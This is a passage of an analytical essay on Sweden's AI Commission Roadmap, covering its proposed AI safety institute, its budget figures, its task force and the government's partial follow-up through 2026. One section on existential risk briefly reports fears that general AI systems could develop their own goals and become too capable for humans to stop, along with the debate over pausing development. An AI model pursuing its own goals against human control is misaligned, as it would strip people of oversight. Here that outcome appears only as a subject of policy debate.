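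The Commission also proposed an institute for AI safety, with 30 million kronor a year and a research fund of 50 million. (The English edition writes "AI security"; the Swedish word *säkerhet* covers both.) The institute would study the risks, publish an annual report and give advice. It would also have a clear duty to point out when a risk was "imaginary or exaggerated". In its *Remissvar gällande AI-kommissionens Färdplan för Sverige (SOU 2025:12)* (2025), the defence research agency FOI agrees that the subject is important but advises against a new authority, and suggests strengthening its own work instead. FOI also complains that the Commission does not mention its activities. This is slightly unfair, since the Roadmap lists FOI among the participants in a cyber defence centre at KTH, but the Commission does seem to have overlooked relevant work.

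The foreword and the slides are in some tension on regulation. Svanberg says that Sweden urgently needs "traffic rules" for AI, while the advice on a slide about Sweden's work in the EU includes "not regulating too early". The two are compatible if he wants rules that set out what people may do, and the Commission fears laws that restrict a technology before anyone understands it. The fear is reasonable. Technology develops faster than law, which legal scholars call the pacing problem, and Larsson (2023) frames the dilemma in the subtitle of *Reglering av AI* as whether the EU is doing too little too late or too much too early. But it is not obvious why a country that cannot wait for complete knowledge before investing should wait before regulating. Lunds universitet found the Commission's attitude to EU rules rather defensive and thought the question was how to regulate AI, not whether to.

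### Existential risk

Svanberg's foreword does not discuss whether AI could threaten human existence, but the Commission does so in a short passage of the Roadmap. It accepts that researchers may develop artificial general intelligence, a system able to carry out a wide variety of tasks, and that some people expect this within a few years. It describes the fear that such systems could develop their own goals and become too capable for humans to stop. It also mentions proposals to pause development, and the counterargument that malicious actors would ignore a pause and benefit from it. The Commission says that society must take the concerns into account, but regrets that parts of the debate have focused on "speculative risks with very low probability".

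Mathias Sundin, one of the Commission's members, was already in a public dispute about such warnings. In the magazine *Quillette* he had portrayed the physicist Max Tegmark as a doomsayer, quoting his prediction that AI would probably wipe out humanity fairly soon. Olle Häggström, a professor of mathematical statistics at Chalmers University of Technology, objected in *What Max Tegmark really said about AI risk* (Häggström, 2024). He accepted the quotation and the translation but disputed Sundin's interpretation. The exchange took place while the Commission was at work. It shows where one member stood, but not who wrote the passage in the Roadmap.

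The passage gives no estimate of the risk and no source for the words "very low". Häggström would not accept them. Heath (2026) reports in *Då är loppet redan kört* that he puts the probability of AI development going very badly for humanity at 10 per cent or more. He also has an argument that holds even if the probability is much lower. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping an opening drawbridge, with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse.

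The Commission could reply that the 1 per cent in the example is assumed, while nobody knows the figure for AI, and that public money should go to risks for which there is evidence. That is a fair point about priorities. But the Commission praises earlier generations for building railways on uncertain evidence, and it asks for more certainty about dangers than about benefits.

People who take severe AI risks seriously would agree with Svanberg that passivity is dangerous, but they would call a country passive if it adopted AI quickly and left its development to others. *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence* (Häggström, 2026) argues that the urgent task is to restrain AI development as soon as possible. In *Bred samlingsregering mot AI-hoten* (Hådén, 2026), a representative of Pause AI Sweden argues that AI is developing faster than society's ability to control it,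 and calls for cooperation between the political blocs.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A Swedish hospital that uses AI to read X-rays does little to bring superintelligence closer, so someone who wants to stop the race between the leading companies could still accept much of Svanberg's case for using AI. The conflict is sharper over what Sweden should argue for abroad. The Commission's objection to a pause is strongest when only responsible developers would observe it. Olsson (2026) similarly argues in *AI är det nya geopolitiska vapnet* that slowing down without an agreement with China would create other dangers. Neither objection rules out a pause that the major powers agree on and can verify.

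By 2026 it was also harder to call the concern speculative. Arpi (2026), in *AI-revolutionen kräver mer än politikersvar*, observes that Swedish politicians wanted to accelerate while the AI companies were calling for brakes and warning that humans could lose control. In a radio debate on 5 September 2026, before the parliamentary election, an interviewer asked Erik Slottner, the minister who had received the Roadmap, about researchers' warnings of a threat to human existence. According to Heath, Slottner did not share their assessment, but said that if it were true, "the race is already run", and that it was naive to think a single Swedish minister could influence China's government. He was right about the limits of his power, but he answered as though the outcome of the largest risk were already decided, even though the Commission had written that the development of AI "is not fated".

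## What he asked of politicians and companies, and what followed

The press conference of 26 November 2024 ended with a list of decisions for the government. On the last slide, AI-kommissionen wrote that there was no time to lose and asked ministers to:

- adopt an AI strategy and start carrying out the Roadmap
- set up a task force in the Prime Minister's Office at once
- decide on 63 of the proposals in the spring amending budget, the bill that adjusts spending for the year already under way
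- start 12 inquiries, with enough money to get going quickly

Svanberg also made the first request in his own name. In Ericsson's translation of the DN article, he asks the government to adopt a strategy based on the Roadmap and says it must also act "here and now".

The 75 items consist of 63 proposals and 12 inquiries. Only 28 of the 63 proposals have a cost of their own. The Commission expected agencies to carry out most of the others within their existing budgets, or counted the cost under another proposal. Two of the 75 items are requests to carry out the Roadmap itself, one by adopting a strategy based on it and the other by funding it in the spring.

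### What the proposals would cost

The AI Commission estimated the cost at 11.5 billion kronor over five years and 16.7 billion over ten. The slides round this to about 12 and 17 billion.

| Area | Largest item | Five years (SEK million) | Ten years (SEK million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Centres of excellence | 3,275 | 6,550 |
| Public sector | AI workshop | 2,205 | 2,265 |
| Skills | Training for university teachers | 2,112 | 2,197 |
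| Computing power | Co-financing of an AI Factory | 1,505 | 1,755 |
| International work | Co-financing of EU digital projects | 1,105 | 2,180 |
| Innovation | Support for start-ups | 540 | 580 |
| Security | Research at Cybercampus Sweden | 450 | 850 |
| Leadership | Task force | 175 | 175 |
| Inquiries | Standard sum for 12 inquiries | 120 | 120 |
| Data | Guidance on handling data | 20 | 40 |
| Total | | 11,507 | 16,712 |

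The three largest five-year items on the slides are research at 4.0 billion, the public sector at 2.2 billion and skills at 2.1 billion. The research figure is about 700 million higher than in the table, probably because it includes the 700 million the Commission also wanted to spend on computing power for researchers.

AI-kommissionen calculated most of the large sums in SOU 2025:12 by simple multiplication. A doctoral student costs about 1 million kronor a year for four years, so 600 would cost 2.4 billion. Three centres of excellence at 100 million a year each would cost 3 billion over ten years. The AI workshop, a shared infrastructure in which public bodies would develop and run AI services, would cost 145 million in the first year and 500 million in each of the next four. The Tax Agency and the Social Insurance Agency, which were to run the workshop, supplied those figures. All the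 sums are gross. The Commission was convinced that the proposals would save money and raise revenue, but it gave no total for these gains because it did not think a reliable estimate existed.

Press reports gave other totals. Ericsson's figure of 12.5 billion kronor over five years seems to come from rounding the yearly cost up to 2.5 billion. Computer Weekly reported €1.5 billion over five years. At the exchange rate of the time, that was about 17 billion kronor, so the magazine probably mistook the ten-year total for the five-year one.

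### "Not a smorgasbord"

Svanberg wrote in the DN article that the list of proposals "is not a smorgasbord", because they reinforce each other and "all parts are needed". The Commission warned in SOU 2025:12 that if the government adopted only some of the proposals, those would have less effect. It gave the example that public bodies cannot make full use of AI without good data, even if the government pays for networks, computing power and training.

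This is convincing for some of the proposals. A small municipality gains little from a shared AI workshop if secrecy law prevents it from sharing the data that the services need. But a library can teach people about AI whether or not Sweden posts technical attachés abroad. The Commission did not estimate how much any proposal depended on the others, and by setting 12 aside for inquiry it accepted that the government would have to begin with part of the list. The claim also makes the Roadmap hard to evaluate, because if the government carried out half of it and little improved, the Commission could blame the half that was not carried out.

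### The task force

Swedish ministries leave much of the work to independent agencies, and municipalities and regions govern themselves. The AI Commission thought this model worked well in normal times but was poorly suited to a technology that affects every sector at once. It wanted temporary, more central control, which it compared to a hospital going into emergency mode.

The task force was to have a state secretary, a minister's closest political deputy, as its chair. Its staff would include specialists in AI, data management, law, security and international negotiation. They would prepare the strategy, check that ministries carried it out, publish an annual report and consult companies, unions and local government. The cost would be 35 million kronor a year, and after five years the government would evaluate whether it still needed the group. The Commission suggested that its own members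 could serve as a scientific advisory council. (It also used the name "task force" for a team of experts in the AI workshop who would help public bodies such as small municipalities, which makes later references to an "AI task force" easy to misread.)

Others had asked for such a group before Svanberg. TechSverige's *AI Commission proposals welcomed* (2024) describes an AI task force as in line with the trade association's own earlier work. The Roadmap mentions that the Productivity Commission had recently proposed a unit in the Prime Minister's Office to coordinate priority issues that cut across ministries.

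In the consultation round, AI Sweden, whose managing director was a member of the Commission, called the task force a good start but wanted it to be permanent and have the power to make decisions. Fackförbundet ST (2025), a union for government employees, defended the existing model. It argued that independent agencies, the ban on ministers deciding individual cases and local self-government help keep public decisions impartial and close to citizens, and that the Commission seemed not to understand their democratic value. The union's criticism applies more to the Commission's account of Swedish government than to the task force, which would have coordinated ministries and had no authority over how an agency decides a case. A permanent task force with more power, as AI Sweden wanted, would be harder to defend against that criticism.

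### What he said about companies

One slide at the press conference described large companies as developing and using AI at full speed, with their own experts and computing power. From outside, they need electricity, digital networks and a well-educated workforce. Small and medium-sized companies need much the same, but they must also be able to buy computing power and get legal advice about what they are allowed to do. The slide also lists finance as a problem for start-ups.

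The Commission proposed no new spending on the electricity and networks that large companies wanted. It supported the government's existing plan for a supply of at least 300 terawatt-hours of electricity by 2045 and asked for an inquiry into the Draghi report's ideas on telecoms. It proposed more direct help for smaller companies, including 805 million kronor over five years for the AI Factory, 100 million a year for promising start-ups, and 8 million a year for a regulatory sandbox at the data protection authority. The slide describes finance more negatively than the Roadmap, in which the Commission found that Swedish venture capital markets generally work well and that only certain high-risk or socially useful projects needed public money.

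When Svanberg spoke about companies, he was therefore mainly asking the state to help them. All four decisions on the last slide were for the government to take. The Roadmap calls on chief executives, boards, ministers and heads of agencies to acquire the necessary AI skills during 2025. The Commission also expected employers to include AI in their normal staff training, but it set no target for how much companies should invest.

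That was partly because a committee of inquiry's job is to advise the government. Still, as a former chief executive of Ericsson and chairman of AB Volvo, Svanberg was unusually well placed to tell other executives what to do. Employers can remove the obstacles that PwC found at Swedish workplaces, such as unclear guidelines, without government action.

Business organisations responded by asking the state for more. Svenskt Näringsliv, the main employers' confederation, agreed with the Commission about 5G but also wanted faster permits, money earmarked for smart electricity grids and an early Swedish position in 6G. TechSverige's *Regeringen har fått färdplanen och remissvaren nu krävs handling* (2025) called for a "GPU deduction" to help small businesses pay for AI processors.

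Companies did not agree with everything. In *Under konstruktion en AI-politik* (2025), the industry association TechSverige said it would rather see agencies get help from private companies when they develop AI. It had important reservations about the workshop but did not oppose it. The Commission had foreseen the objection that the workshop might distort competition, and answered that the workshop would meet an unmet need and would have to satisfy stricter security requirements.

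### The government's first year

Slottner's first reply was friendly but committed him to little. In the Swedish Ministry of Finance's press release, he says that Sweden must take the lead in AI and that the proposals will be "extremely interesting" to read. Computer Weekly quotes him as saying that he shares the Commission's sense of urgency and that "We must act now".

In December 2024 the government adopted a research bill that included graduate schools and clusters of excellence in AI. Slottner later listed it first among the Commission's proposals that the government had acted on. But a research bill takes far longer than a few weeks to prepare, so the Roadmap is unlikely to have caused it. Several ministry officials had served as experts to the Commission, and the ministries and the Commission may have influenced each other.

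Sweden had also asked the EU for an AI Factory before the Commission reported, which an earlier decision to build a new supercomputer, Arrhenius, had made possible. The factory, called Mimer, is at Linköping University. The Commission then asked for Swedish co-financing, and the government included money for this in its 2026 budget.

TechSverige argued in *The AI Commission should use the time and continue its work* (2024) that the Commission should carry on because about six months of its assignment remained and some issues needed further investigation. Slottner declined by letter and sent the report out for several months of consultation, which TechSverige described with disappointment in *AI race in government?* (2025). In its consultation reply, TechSverige complained that the round had in most cases delayed the work. Fackförbundet ST also thought the Commission should have used all its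 time, but its reason was that the Commission had treated several questions superficially.

Both complaints have some merit. Many proposals were imprecise, and a few more months of work might have produced draft laws that the government could act on. But a consultation round also lets those who would have to carry out a proposal point out its faults. Örebro universitet, for example, objected that only 13 of the 75 proposals concerned skills, although people cannot benefit from AI without them.

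The number of proposals is a poor measure of priority, and skills would have received about 18 per cent of the money over five years. The university might have made a stronger case by pointing to the timing, since spending on skills was to fall from 607 million kronor in the third year to 217 million in the fourth, and to 85 million in total for years six to ten.

The spring budget fell far short of what the Commission had asked for. Göteborgs Stad (2025) noted that the budget contained money for the AI workshop, a regulatory sandbox, media and information literacy, and training Swedish language models. Media literacy received an extra 2 million kronor a year.

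In June 2025 the government appointed an inquiry into methods that let agencies share data without revealing personal details, such as replacing real records with artificial ones. This decision can be traced to the Roadmap with more confidence, because Finansdepartementet's *Presentationsbilder från pressträff den 18 juni om ny utredning för ökad datadelning* presents the inquiry as part of it. The Commission had mainly asked for research and guidance on these methods, while the government wanted draft laws and possibly shared technical services.

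### How much money the government granted

Rashid Farivar, a member of parliament for the Sweden Democrats, asked Slottner which of the 75 proposals the government had started or carried out, which it was still preparing and which it considered less urgent. Slottner answered on 26 November 2025, exactly a year after Svanberg handed him the Roadmap. In Finansdepartementet's *Uppföljning av regeringens arbete med AI-kommissionens färdplan för Sverige*, he gives examples of progress and says that ministries are preparing many other issues. He does not say how many proposals the government has carried out or name any that it has rejected.

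The government proposed 479 million kronor for AI and data in 2026 and expected to spend about 500 million a year from 2027 to 2030. The money was for the AI workshop, the Mimer factory, the data protection authority's sandbox, guidance on handling data, and Swedish co-financing of EU digital projects. These all match proposals in the Roadmap, although Slottner also credits the package to an agreement between the government and the Sweden Democrats, whose votes the government relied on in parliament.

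Over five years this comes to roughly 2.5 billion kronor, a little over a fifth of what the Commission had asked for. The comparison is rough because the package includes some measures that are not in the Roadmap and leaves out AI spending elsewhere in the budget. For example, the innovation programme Advanced Digitalisation was to receive at least 570 million kronor in 2026, though only part of that is for AI.

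The comparison is more direct for research, the Commission's largest item. The Commission wanted 540 million kronor a year for centres of excellence and graduate schools. According to Regeringen's *Handlingsplan för Sveriges AI-strategi*, the Swedish Research Council plans to set aside at least 100 million a year for AI in its programme of clusters and graduate schools. The innovation agency Vinnova also supports clusters in which AI is one of several priorities, but the plan gives no separate sum for AI in those clusters.

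The AI workshop has made the most progress of the expensive proposals. The government first gave the Tax Agency and the Social Insurance Agency 30 million kronor to study how it could work. Regeringen's *Uppdrag till Försäkringskassan och Skatteverket att etablera en AI-verkstad* (2026), dated 8 January, then ordered them to open a limited version by 1 July. The government expects the full workshop in 2030, whereas the Commission had planned for it to be fully established by the end of its second year. Most public bodies had told the Commission they wanted shared infrastructure, which may explain why this proposal fared better than others.

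### The strategy of February 2026

The government met Svanberg's first request when it adopted an AI strategy on 19 February 2026, almost a year later than the spring 2025 date that the Commission he led had wanted. The Commission's influence on the strategy is well documented. The government says it based the strategy on two documents, the Roadmap and the general digital strategy of May 2025, which itself drew partly on the Commission's conclusions.

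The government also took up the Commission's top-ten goal, but not its deadline or its choice of index. In the strategy's foreword, Kristersson and Slottner write only that Sweden will reach the top ten "in time" (*med tiden*), and the government left it to two agencies to propose indicators.

Several new measures closely follow the Roadmap. According to the Swedish Ministry of Finance's *Sweden’s first comprehensive AI strategy aims for top-10 ranking* (2026), the government will appoint a national coordinator for Swedish language models and propose a law to make it easier for agencies to share data. It has also given more than 100 agencies tasks on AI and data. In the action plan, the government adds a dialogue with data centre builders and promises talks with unions and employers about AI at work. The Commission had asked for all of these measures in some form and had not priced any of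 them separately, so the government could agree to them fairly easily.

The government says the plan covers large parts of the Commission's proposals, but it had decided on two of the plan's measures, the electricity target and the launch of Cybercampus Sweden, before the Commission reported. An inquiry into how Sweden should adapt to the EU's AI Act, also in the plan, had already begun in September 2024. The plan leaves out the Commission's proposals for an AI safety institute and a hub giving everyone free AI tools.

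The task force is also missing. Slottner did not mention it in his answer to parliament, and TechSverige was still asking for it in June 2025. The government assigned follow-up of the strategy to the Agency for Digital Government and the Post and Telecom Authority. *Uppdrag till Myndigheten för digital förvaltning och Post- och telestyrelsen* (Regeringen, 2026) requires them to report jointly every February from 2027 to 2030 and allows each to spend at most 1.5 million kronor on the task in 2026. Their combined limit of 3 million kronor is less than a tenth of the task force's proposed budget. The two agencies can measure progress and suggest measures, but they cannot settle disputes between ministries. The main reason for placing the task force with the prime minister was to settle such disputes.

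So the government adopted the strategy without the body that the Commission wanted to carry it out. AI Sweden (2026) welcomed the clear goals but said that reaching them would take courageous leadership and substantial investment. It had said much the same about the Roadmap a year earlier.

Work on computing power continued. The English version, Swedish Government's *Sweden’s AI strategy*, says that the government would like one of the EU's planned AI gigafactories, which are very large computing centres, if Sweden can meet the finance and energy requirements. Regeringen's *Nästa steg i satsningen på europeiska AI-gigafabriker* (2026), dated 22 October, announces that the Tax Agency may join a procurement agreement with the EU's supercomputing body. Svanberg deserves no particular credit for this step, because the gigafactories are an EU initiative. Kristersson was still prime minister on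 4 December 2026, when he gave the speech published as Regeringen's *Regeringsförklaringen den 4 december 2026* (2026), so a change of prime minister cannot explain what remained undone.

### The Swedish AI Reform

The Commission had wanted the state to investigate how everyone in Sweden could get free access to AI tools of proven quality. It modelled the idea on the 1998 home PC reform, which helped employees get computers at home. It proposed 10 million kronor a year for the AI hub but did not estimate the cost of the tools themselves, which could have become one of the largest in the Roadmap.

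In 2025 a private foundation, the Swedish AI Reform, took up a similar idea and set out to give free AI tools to public bodies, civil society and universities. Svanberg, who had spent a year asking the state to pay for wider use of AI, is one of its donors. The foundation's offer is narrower than the Commission's idea, because a pensioner or a small company outside these organisations would not get the tools.
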